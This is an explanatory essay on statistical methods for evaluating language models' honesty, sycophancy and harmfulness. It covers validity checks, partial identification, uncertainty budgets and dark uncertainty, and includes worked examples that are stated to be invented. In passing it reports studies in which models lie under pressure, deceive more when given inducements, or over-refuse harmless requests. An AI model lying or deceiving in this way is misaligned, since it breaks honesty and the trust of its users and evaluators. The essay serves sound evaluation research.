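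The first check, asking what people would do about a bad score, needs only judgement. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits such as intelligence and anxiety, offers further checks that use data. Psychologists can't observe these traits directly, so they infer them from answers to test questions. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) points out that AI evaluators are in the same position and proposes combining metrology with psychometrics.

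### Convergence, distinctness and composites

Measures of one property have convergent validity if they agree. For example, people who score high on one anxiety questionnaire should also score high on another. A measure has discriminant validity if it agrees less well with measures of other properties. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity with a table of correlations between measures of several traits, each measured by several methods. The table can show when two measures agree only because they share a method. For instance, questionnaires on unrelated traits may correlate because some people tick "yes" to everything.

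For language models, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. It is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A high correlation can mislead. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. General capability can have the same effect among language models. A partial correlation removes the influence of such a third factor z:

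r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose two honesty tests correlate at 0.70 with each other and each correlates at 0.80 with capability. Their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, so most of their agreement comes from capability.

These checks assume a common cause. Thermometers agree because they all respond to the same temperature, whereas a composite index adds up parts that may be unrelated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition, such as heart rate and breathing. These signs need not correlate, so a low correlation doesn't count against the score. But it would be odd to report a baby's condition as a range from the worst sign to the best.

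A ministry that wants to know the total harm a chatbot does needs a sum with stated weights. Insults and help for criminals both contribute to that total, whether or not the same models produce both. A range is suitable only when each definition is meant to cover the whole property.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks. The benchmark makers described the property they measured as a composite in 61% of cases and as a single whole in 37%. About 22% gave no definition, and another 37% gave a contested one, as makers of harmlessness benchmarks often do. Only 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, which is the first step in checking convergence.

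### Honesty, accuracy and capability

TruthfulQA, from 2021, shows why discriminant validity matters. Its 817 questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and researchers often used it to test honesty. At first, larger models did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. The trend reversed with later, even larger models.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely such benchmarks track general capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then scored each model's capability by its position on the one dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71% of the variance. TruthfulQA scores correlated with these capability scores at 0.81, about the same as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. The capability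 tests correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average.

If honesty means that statements match the world, a model that knows more should score higher, so this result doesn't make TruthfulQA a bad test. But it counts against using TruthfulQA to measure Ruth's kind of honesty, which depends on whether a model contradicts itself.

Even the scoring formula can matter. *Safetywashing* compared two measures of calibration. The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The other measure, which compares a model's confidence only with how often it is right at that level of confidence, had a correlation of 0.20. An evaluator who uses the Brier score to compare models' calibration is therefore mostly comparing their accuracy.

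MASK, the 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, uses a three-step test to separate honesty from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

1. The model gets a prompt that creates a reason to lie, for instance in a press statement. It also gets the question three times in neutral form. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions check whether related answers fit the same belief.
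2. A judge model converts each response into a value for the proposition, or records that the response doesn't commit to one.
3. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model lied. If the belief differs from the known answer, the model was inaccurate.

A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4%, and says so under pressure, is therefore honest but inaccurate.

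Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model without a consistent belief can't be scored as lying on MASK, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Small models may therefore score well on honesty partly because they have fewer stable beliefs to contradict.

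Other tests suggest that honesty and accuracy are separate properties. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test on openly available models, in which larger models tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation for government use, GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality, 0.76, and the lowest for honesty, 0.14. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models, the two scores still showed a weak positive trend.

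### Whether tests of dishonesty agree with one another

It is harder to tell whether the definitions that remain after removing accuracy describe one property. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no relationship between another measure of dishonesty and MASK's lying rate among the models that had both scores. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' honesty on MASK with how often they won a game as the deceiver, and found a correlation of −0.16, which is not statistically significant. But the game measures skill at deceiving, and a model can have that skill without being inclined to use it.

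Wu and colleagues found a positive correlation between their scores for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention. Both scores came from the same logic puzzles, so the shared method may explain some of the correlation.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or defer to them, is a narrower property than dishonesty, but tests of it also give inconsistent results. Syco-bench has four tests, including one of whether a model sides with the user in an argument and one of whether it plays along with delusions, and the correlations between them are generally weak. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. The first tests whether models give up correct answers when users object, and the second measures excessive validation in personal advice. Of the 106 experts they surveyed,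 94% called sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

A difference in test conditions can be mistaken for a difference in definition. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models with and without inducements to deceive. All nine deceived more with an inducement, and some that rarely deceived without one became much more deceptive, enough to reverse the ranking. An evaluator who scores models by Ruth's definition in ordinary use and by Omar's under pressure might find no correlation, even if the two definitions always agreed under the same conditions.

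Published scores can't settle the case of Ruth and Omar, because few of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues reviewed cover true but misleading statements. The evaluator has to label the same answers under both definitions.

### Harm and the effect of scoring methods

Some harm benchmarks agree closely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Many models that refuse harmful requests thus also refuse harmless ones, and averaging the two kinds of score would hide this.

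A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was only 0.01, which is good evidence against using a single "safety" score.

The names of the factors are less certain, as the researchers acknowledge. The factors also match how the benchmarks score answers. Language models judge the answers in all four benchmarks in the first group, while the two in the third group, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, search for fixed strings of text. AdvBench, like HarmBench, is supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, so the scoring method may be what separates it from the first group.

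Desai and colleagues found such effects on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they grouped the scoring formats into just judge models and everything else, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

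Different kinds of harm can look very similar when measured by the same method. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed one multilingual benchmark of harmful requests and found that a single dimension dominated refusals across all types of harm. This finding supports putting help with fraud and help with burglary in one range, but it doesn't apply to rude answers to innocent requests, which the benchmark wasn't designed to elicit.

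### A rule for splitting the list

The evaluator should start with the definitions that the purpose and likely remedy give no reason to separate, and score the same answers against each definition using the same method. The scores can then change the grouping.

A definition is removed from the group if it clearly correlates more strongly with an outside property than with the other definitions. To test this, Desai and colleagues take a benchmark's average correlation with tests of the outside property, ignoring signs, and subtract its average correlation with the other tests in its own group. For accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), meaning that the score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with the other tests of bias.

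The evaluator should also remove a definition if its correlation with the others is low and there are enough models to rule out a high correlation. *Safetywashing* treats anything below 0.4 as low. Definitions that correlate above about 0.7, which is typical of tests of similar abilities, can stay together if the agreement doesn't come from capability. If the correlation is between these limits, or there are too few models, the evaluator should keep the original judgement and report that the data didn't settle the matter. The limits are conventions, so the evaluator should set them before seeing any scores.

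In an invented example, an evaluator scored five models under Ruth's definition, Omar's definition and the definition that requires statements to match the world.

| Model | Ruth's definition | Omar's definition | Statements match the world | Rank for general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 83% | 71% | 4 |
| B | 97% | 88% | 62% | 5 |
| C | 91% | 79% | 84% | 1 |
| D | 89% | 74% | 66% | 3 |
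| E | 96% | 90% | 78% | 2 |

Ruth's and Omar's definitions rank the models almost identically, with only B and E swapped, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The third definition has a correlation of −0.3 with Ruth's and 0.0 with Omar's, but 0.9 with capability. Its statistic is 0.9 − (0.3 + 0.0)/2 = 0.75, which excludes it from the group. The statistic is −0.1 for Ruth's definition and −0.25 for Omar's, so both remain in it.

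Some of the agreement between Ruth and Omar is automatic, because Omar counts every answer that Ruth counts. The evaluator should therefore also compare Ruth's scores with only the answers that Omar adds, which are 11%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 6% of the total for models A to E. Ranking the models by these answers, from fewest to most, again gives a correlation of 0.9 with Ruth's ranking. Models that assert fewer things they reject as false also tend to mislead less often with true statements.

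The evaluator can now report model A's honesty as 83–94% and its accuracy separately as 71%. The evaluator also reports model C's accuracy separately, even though its accuracy of 84% happens to fall within its honesty range of 79–91%.

### Few models that resemble each other

Five models are very few. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of these rankings have a correlation of at least 0.9 with Ruth's, so chance alone would produce such agreement about 4% of the time. Low correlations are even less informative. The 12 models in *Lies We Can See* gave a correlation of −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0.5, which includes both strong disagreement and moderate agreement. If the measured correlation is 0.7, about 23 independent models are needed for the interval to exclude 0.4.

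Models are also seldom independent. Those from one developer often share training data and methods, so ten models from two families provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by resampling whole families (31 in total) rather than single models.

Similarity between models also lowers the correlation itself. The expected value is

r(measured) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂),

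where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the same as the standard uncertainty of Ruth's result. Half of the variance is then noise. If Omar's scores are equally noisy and the errors are independent, even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.5. With a standard deviation of 5 points between models, it would appear as 0.94.

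An evaluator who has too few models can deliberately change one instead. If training it to stop lying also makes it mislead less with true statements, the two behaviours probably have a common cause. Ye and colleagues describe such an experiment on sycophancy, in which researchers could adjust a model's tendency to agree with users independently of its tendency to praise them.

Evidence from models' internal activity is mixed on whether the definitions describe one property. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize truthfulness. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, mostly worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well, so the model's activity also contained a signal common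 to all of them. The training that turns a model into a chatbot moved its representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds. Two definitions may therefore agree for one generation of models and disagree for the next, so evaluators should repeat the test on new models.

A reliably low correlation would show that a model's score under one definition is a poor guide to its score under the other, so a buyer who cares about both would need a separate score for each. It wouldn't show that "honesty" is an incoherent concept. People can understand why lying and misleading both count as dishonest, even if some models only lie and others only mislead.

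## Estimating the spread across definitions

When several definitions of a property are admissible, the evaluator gets a rate for each and has to state how far apart the rates are. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, and an evaluator labels every answer under three admissible definitions of honesty. Ruth's lenient definition gives an honesty rate of 0.81. Omar's definition also counts as dishonest any answer that misleads with true statements, and gives 0.74. The strictest definition adds answers that withhold a fact the user clearly needed, and gives 0.62.

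An evaluator can treat the definitions as a fixed list, as a source of uncertainty about a single value, or as a sample from a larger population of definitions, and this choice changes the interval calculated from the same data.

| Method | How it treats the definitions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Range, widened for the rate under any one definition | A fixed list | 0.612–0.816 |
| Range, widened to contain all the rates at once | A fixed list | 0.610–0.818 |
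| GUM combination with a coverage factor of 2 | Limits of a single unknown value | 0.605–0.825 |
| Variance component | A random sample of definitions | 0.48–0.96, for the population's mean |

The top three intervals look almost the same, but they make different claims, and the 95% doesn't hold equally well for each of them.

### Uncertainty within each definition

All of the methods use the within-definition uncertainty of each rate. With 10,000 independent prompts, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0049 for the strict definition, 0.0044 for the middle one and 0.0039 for the lenient one. These uncertainties are all less than half a percentage point, while the rates differ by up to 19 points.

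Language models often answer the same prompt differently when asked again. If the evaluator collects r answers to each of n prompts, the standard uncertainty of the rate is

u = √((B + W/r)/n),

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. For the strict definition, B + W is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.236. Suppose W is 0.05. Five answers per prompt would then lower the standard uncertainty only from 0.0049 to 0.0044. An evaluator who treated the 50,000 answers as independent would report 0.0022, half the correct figure.

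Repeated runs are still useful because they show how large W is. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use judge models, repeats each measurement three times because one run isn't enough to calculate a test's noise floor.

Clustering among prompts has a larger effect. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 1,000 scenarios, each worded ten ways, and the labels within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the rate grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the standard uncertainty nearly doubles, to 0.0093 for the strict definition. The 10,000 prompts then provide as much information as about 2,700 independent ones. The GUM (JCGM, 2008) warns that the usual formulas may be inappropriate for correlated observations.

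Ignoring clusters can also make uncertainty look too large. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside "scaffolds", programs that make a model work in several steps. Because the models answered largely the same items each time, much of the variation between items cancels out when two conditions are compared. When Gringras corrected the standard errors for this, 13 of 54 results changed from non-significant to significant, and none changed the other way.

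The wording of a judge model's instructions adds uncertainty that repeated runs with the same wording can't detect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge scores 210 responses under three paraphrases of the same scoring instruction. In an accompanying simulation, the judge's scores were perfectly consistent as long as the wording stayed the same, so repeating the original instruction would have shown no variance. Using three paraphrases gave an estimate of 0.177, close to the true variance of 0.175.

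### Reporting the range

The simplest method is to report the lowest and highest rates, 0.62 and 0.81, and widen the range at both ends to account for sampling error. The statistical methods for this come from partial identification, a field of econometrics that Charles Manski did much to develop. It deals with quantities that data can narrow to a range but can't determine exactly, no matter how much data there is.

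The standard example is missing data. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people answer a survey question and 540 of them say yes. The share of all 1,000 who would say yes is then between 54%, if the other 100 would all say no, and 64%, if they would all say yes. A survey of a million people with the same share of missing answers would estimate both limits more precisely, but they would still be ten points apart. Similarly, using more prompts gives more precise estimates of 0.62 and 0.81 but doesn't remove the gap between them.

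If L and H are the lowest and highest measured rates and u(L) and u(H) are their standard uncertainties, the widened interval is

[L − c·u(L), H + c·u(H)].

The choice of c depends on what the interval should contain. With c = 1.96, the interval runs from 0.610 to 0.818 and contains the whole range with a probability of at least 95%. The interval can miss either end of the range, so this value of c allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, or at most 5% in total.

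Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that a narrower interval is enough to contain a single value. If that value is at the low end of a wide range, there is practically no chance that it lies above the interval, so the full 5% chance of error can go to the low end. The same is true of the high end, so c = 1.645 works whichever end the value is near, and gives an interval from 0.612 to 0.816. Whichever of the three definitions a buyer picks, the interval contains the model's true rate under that definition with at least 95% probability.

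With 10,000 prompts, the two intervals differ in total width by only about 0.003 before rounding, but with 200 prompts they would be 0.564–0.856 and 0.553–0.864. Imbens and Manski call the choice between them substantive and say that it depends on the application. A buyer who will apply one definition can use the narrower interval. Someone who reports publicly that the rate is between these limits under every admissible definition needs the wider one, because the claim is false if even one rate falls outside.

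The smaller value of c fails if the range is very narrow. If the definitions all gave the same rate, the true value would be at both ends at once, and an interval with c = 1.645 would contain it only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore choose c so that

Φ(c + w/u) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where w is the width of the range, u is the larger of the two standard uncertainties and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the honesty example, w is 39 times u, so c is 1.645. If w were only half of u, c would be about 1.77, and for w = 0 it would be 1.96.

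Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that this correction relies on an unusually precise estimate of the width, with an error that shrinks as the width approaches zero. The three honesty definitions meet this condition because each stricter definition counts more answers as dishonest without dropping any. The width is then the share of answers on which the strictest and most lenient definitions differ, and a share near zero has a small sampling error. The condition fails when two definitions disagree in both directions, because they can give the same rate while differing on many answers. In that case, the evaluator can use c = 1.96, which is always safe.

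An interval across definitions also means something different from an interval for missing data. In the survey, only one number between 54% and 64% is correct, whereas in the honesty example 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81 are each correct for their own definition, and no fact is missing. The same calculation works for both because it only requires the value in question to lie between the two limits, but describing 0.612–0.816 as an interval for "the true honesty rate" would be a mistake.

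A range depends only on its lowest and highest values, so the rules for admitting definitions matter more than the statistical method. But sampling noise alone can widen a range. If an evaluator tested 20 definitions that all had a true rate of 0.74, using a separate set of 200 prompts for each, the lowest and highest measured rates would typically be about 12 points apart. Scoring the same answers under every definition avoids most of this, because sampling error then affects the measured rates in similar ways.

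### When the labels come from a judge model

Partial identification can also account for labelling errors within a definition, much as it bounds a classifier's accuracy when some items have several valid labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, consider an evaluator who has only language models' labels and wants to know the true share θ of items with some property. Suppose a judge gives the label to a share m of all items. If it recognizes at least a share a of the items that have the property and correctly rejects at least a share b of those that don't, then

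(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses, 65% of which experts had judged toxic. GPT-4 called 56.2% toxic. It correctly labeled 79.5% of the toxic responses and 87.1% of the non-toxic ones, which puts the true share between 49.7% and 70.7%. When they also allowed for the limited size of the sample they used to check GPT-4, the bounds widened to 46.8% and 74.4%.

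If we know nothing about the judges' accuracy, the true share could be anything from 0 to 100%. Agreement between many models doesn't narrow this range, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge model produced the labels in the honesty example and, under each definition, correctly labeled at least 95% of the honest answers and at least 95% of the dishonest ones. The strict definition's rate then lies between 0.600 and 0.653, and the lenient definition's between 0.800 and 0.853. The range across definitions grows from 0.62–0.81 to 0.600–0.853, before accounting for sampling error. Even a judge with 95% accuracy contributes far more uncertainty here than the choice of prompts.

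The evaluator has to calculate these bounds separately for each definition. Chen and colleagues note that when prompts contain substantively different questions, the answers have no single underlying truth. Pooling a judge's labels under the strict and lenient definitions would therefore give bounds that don't correspond to any single quantity.

### Treating the range as a probability distribution

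Metrologists often know only that a quantity lies between two limits. JCGM's rule is then to assume a rectangular distribution, in which every value between the limits is equally probable. The best estimate is the midpoint, and the standard uncertainty is half the distance between the limits divided by √3. JCGM gives the example of the thermal expansion of copper, for which a handbook lists a value and the largest error it should have.

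For the honesty rates, the midpoint is 0.715 and half the width is 0.095, so the standard uncertainty is 0.095/√3, or 0.0548. Adding the variance from sampling gives

u = √(0.0548² + 0.0049²) = 0.0551.

With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.715 ± 0.110, or 0.605 to 0.825.

As with the gap between 94% and 83%, the midpoint isn't the rate under any of the definitions. The coverage factor is also wrong, because it gives about 95% coverage for a normal distribution, but a rectangular distribution has no tails, so 1.73 standard uncertainties on either side of the midpoint cover all of it. JCGM recommends a factor from the normal distribution only if no assumed rectangular component dominates, and here the rectangular component accounts for 99% of the variance.

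Using the correct 95% interval for the rectangle would not fix this. That interval covers the middle 95% of the rectangle's width, from about 0.625 to 0.805, so it leaves out 0.62 and 0.81, the rates under two of the three definitions. Trimming the extremes makes sense for an uncertain physical quantity, where they are only two of many possible values, but in this example they are actual results.

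JCGM also allows the rectangular distribution only when there is no specific knowledge about the values between the limits. Here the evaluator knows that there are exactly three rates. Giving each a probability of one third produces a mean of 0.723 and a standard deviation of 0.078, so the rectangle understates the spread by almost a third. A rectangle fits better when the definitions differ only in where they draw a vague line and the rate changes in small steps, as it does for the answers about locks.

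The more basic problem is that it is only sometimes clear what the probabilities are about. It is clear, for example, if a customer sues a company that promised an "honest" chatbot, and the judge will have to choose a definition. The company's lawyer might give the strict definition a probability of 50%, the middle one 30% and the lenient one 20%. These are ordinary probabilities about a future event. If the contract requires a rate of at least 0.70, the company has an even chance of winning. Someone who saw only the weighted mean, 0.694, would wrongly conclude that the company is likely to lose narrowly. Even in this case, the lawyer learns more from the three rates with their probabilities than from a mean and a standard uncertainty.

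In a public report, by contrast, usually nobody will choose a single definition that counts. The probabilities assigned to the definitions are then only a convention that makes the formula work, unless they describe people's preferences or there is a uniquely correct definition to discover.

An evaluator who uses the GUM's method anyway should check for double counting. Suppose the within-definition uncertainty is estimated from disagreements between raters who never saw a written definition. Some of them probably applied the strict definition and some the lenient one, so their disagreement already includes part of the spread across definitions. Adding the uncertainty from the rectangular distribution would count that part twice. JCGM gives the same warning about physical effects that already contribute to the observed scatter.

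### Treating the definitions as a sample

Psychologists have long dealt with scores that depend on which questions a test contains and who marks them. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variance of scores into a component for each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts generalizability theory with classical test theory, which combines all errors into a single term. An evaluator can treat the choice of definition as another source of variance.

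This treats the three definitions as a random sample from a population of admissible definitions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar assumption about prompts, calling its three prompt types "sampled operationalizations from a broader universe" of common strategies.

The three honesty rates have a mean of 0.723 and a sample standard deviation of 0.096, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.096/√3 = 0.055. With only three values, the coverage factor for 95% is 4.3 instead of 2, and the interval for the mean across the population of definitions runs from 0.48 to 0.96. An interval for the rate under one more definition from that population would run from about 0.25 to beyond 1. Three definitions are far too few to describe the population, even if it exists.

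It is doubtful that definitions form a distribution that a panel could sample. A panel picks definitions for particular reasons, often because they differ, rather than at random. JCGM makes a similar objection about methods of measurement. Other methods of apparently equal validity might give systematically different results, but they don't form a distribution from which someone can readily draw samples.

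The interval also shrinks as the list of definitions grows, even though the range of rates can only widen or stay the same. With 30 definitions and the same standard deviation, the standard uncertainty of the mean would fall to 0.018, and the interval would shrink to about 0.69–0.76. This would be a more precise estimate of the average over a population of definitions, but anyone who wanted the rate under a particular definition would face at least as much variation as before.

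Variance components are more useful when an evaluator has scores for many systems. They show whether changing the definition moves all the scores together or affects some systems more than others. For the five models that were scored under Ruth's and Omar's definitions in the test of whether the two belong together, an analysis of variance gives these components, in squared percentage points:

| Source | Variance | Share |
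|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 21.4 | 26% |
| Differences between definitions that affect all models equally | 55.1 | 67% |
| Differences that depend on both model and definition, including noise | 5.7 | 7% |

To find out how reliably one definition ranks the models, the evaluator can ignore the variance component for definitions, because it affects all the models equally. The generalizability coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 1, is then 21.4/(21.4 + 5.7), or 0.79. The evaluator has to include that component to find out how well a score under one definition represents a model's level of honesty under either, and the coefficient then falls to 21.4/82.2, or 0.26. *AI Cartography* (2026) makes the general point that which variance counts as "true" and which as "error" depends on the decision. But the component for definitions is estimated from a single difference between two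 averages, so its size is very uncertain.

Collecting more prompts reduces only some components of the uncertainty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* calls running more items the field's "reflexive response" to noise and says it is futile against one component of a benchmark's error. Likewise, the 55.1 in the table would be about as large with a million prompts.

Gringras reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a safety score combined from four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. With so few benchmarks, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the combined score is worthless or very good. A low coefficient would be unsurprising, since the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, and probably don't measure a single property.

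### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis avoids the assumption of random sampling. The researcher lists every reasonable choice in an analysis, runs all the combinations and reports all the results. A closely related method, specification curve analysis, plots the results in order of size. Researchers developed these methods because someone free to choose among many analyses can usually find one that gives the answer they want.

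Suppose the evaluator combines the three honesty definitions with two judge models, two wordings of the instructions and two ways of treating unfinished answers. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 rates. If the rates range from 0.60 to 0.64 under the strict definition and from 0.79 to 0.83 under the lenient one, the definition affects the rate much more than the other choices do.

The analysis assumes that the list of choices is complete and that each combination is reasonable. It doesn't assign probabilities to the combinations, so the share of rates below a threshold isn't the model's chance of falling short, though readers may read it that way. If eight of the 24 rates are below 0.70, the share is one in three because eight of the analyses use the strict definition. Adding a second, almost identical strict definition would raise the share to 16 of 32 without any change in the model.

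Researchers should also separate choices about what to measure from choices about how to measure it. Gringras listed 29 possible choices and built the main curve from three: which benchmarks to include, which models to include and how to score answers that the software couldn't read. These had three, three and two options, which gave 18 analyses for each scaffold, and a broader exploratory curve had 384. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark changes the property that the combined score describes, while the rule for unreadable answers only changes how well the score describes it. If one range combines both kinds of choice, a reader can't tell whether to ask for a clearer definition or better software.

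When a panel has deliberately chosen three definitions, reporting the plain range requires the fewest doubtful assumptions, and a multiverse analysis is a good way to check how much the remaining choices matter. The GUM's combination is suitable when the gaps between definitions are negligible or when somebody will actually choose a definition. Variance components are worth calculating when there are many systems and at least a moderate number of definitions.

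### Ranges for single items and for whole definitions

An evaluator can calculate the range across definitions in two ways, one of which makes it too wide. Suppose a panel has accepted three definitions of practical help to a wrongdoer. Under the first, an output is harmful if it gives information that a beginner couldn't quickly find elsewhere. Under the second, it is harmful if it is detailed enough for someone to attempt a step of the crime, and under the third, if it makes a harmful action materially easier. The evaluator applies each definition to the same 1,000 outputs.

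| Number of outputs | Hard to find | Detailed | Lowers the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 20 | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| 10 | Harmless | Harmful | Harmless |
| 20 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| 20 | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| 890 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Harmful in total | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The harm rate for the 1,000 outputs is 6%, 7% or 8%, depending on which of the three definitions the evaluator uses. Going through the outputs one by one, the evaluator finds 40 that are harmful under all three definitions and 70 that are harmful under some but not all. These counts give a range of 4% to 11%, which is much wider than the spread in the harm rate across definitions.

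The item-by-item range switches definitions from one output to the next. To reach 4%, it applies to every disputed output whichever definition makes it harmless, and to reach 11%, whichever makes it harmful. This is the same inconsistency that lets a classifier score well by following a different definition for each answer. If y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, d stands for the definition and the average is over outputs, then

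average of min(y over d) ≤ min over d of the average of y,

and the corresponding inequality holds in reverse for the maximum. The item-by-item range can therefore never be narrower than the range across definitions.

The two ranges are the same if the definitions differ only in strictness, as in the honesty example. They can differ greatly if the definitions apply to different outputs. If ten definitions each classify 7% of the outputs as harmful, and no output is harmful under more than one of them, the item-by-item range is 0% to 70%, even though the rate under every definition is 7%.

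The item-by-item range is still wider than the range across definitions after both are widened to allow for sampling error. With c = 1.645, the range across definitions is 4.8% to 9.4%, and the item-by-item range is 3.0% to 12.6%.

The item-by-item figure of 11% is the share of outputs that are harmful under at least one definition. A company should use it to find out how many outputs could draw a justified complaint from someone. This share is a different measurand from the harm rate, so the company shouldn't call it the upper limit of that rate. An evaluator who has only valid response sets, with no record of which label belongs to which definition, has to use the item-by-item range and should state that it is probably too wide.

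### Dark uncertainty

So far, the evaluator has known which definition produced each rate. But often several teams believe they are measuring the same thing, and their results still differ by more than their stated uncertainties can account for. Metrologists call the unreported uncertainty behind this extra spread "dark uncertainty".

The term "dark uncertainty" comes from analytical chemistry. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, compared the uncertainties that laboratories had calculated by the GUM's approach with the scatter between results for the same methods. The calculated uncertainties were generally much smaller than the scatter. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) gives two main reasons. Chemists easily overlook important contributions to the uncertainty, and they may unconsciously select the information that makes their measurements look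 good.

*Titanic overconfidence*, the 2026 paper on semiconductor manufacturing, reanalyses three example measurements of a printed line about 13 nanometres (nm) wide. An electron microscope that looks through the sample gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, one that scans its surface gave 13.4 ± 0.2 nm, and a method based on X-ray scattering gave 12.6 ± 0.3 nm, all with 95% coverage. The surface scan's interval, from 13.2 to 13.6 nm, doesn't overlap the X-ray interval, from 12.3 to 12.9 nm.

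Engineers combine such methods in the hope of getting more precise results. If all three were unbiased measurements of one width, weighting them by their stated uncertainties would give about 13.1 ± 0.15 nm, an interval that contains none of the three measured values. *Titanic overconfidence* favors a random effects model, which adds a variance for the unexplained differences between methods. The model gives 13.0 nm with an interval from 12.2 to 13.8 nm, and estimates the dark uncertainty at 0.5 nm, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. The uncertainty of the combined result is then up to five times as large as when a common value is assumed.

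One possible cause of the scatter is an unnoticed difference in definition, since "linewidth" can refer to different parts of the line, and a scattering method averages over a larger area than a microscope does. But the tools, laboratories, people and physical models behind each method can cause the same kind of scatter. The comparison doesn't show which was responsible, so dark uncertainty is a reason to look for a difference in definition but not proof of one.

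AI evaluations can differ in the same way. Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions with and without a list of possible answers. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 19.6 percentage points higher without the list. Software extracted the choice from the list, whereas a judge model scored the free answers, so the gap could come from the models' behaviour, the scoring or both. A reader who saw only two "non-sycophancy rates" with small error bars could not tell that the formats differed.

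Suppose three teams measure a model's honesty with the same written definition and get 81%, 83% and 88%, each with a standard uncertainty of one point. The variance of the three results is 13 squared points, of which the stated uncertainties explain 1. A rough estimate of the dark uncertainty is √(13 − 1), or about 3.5 points.

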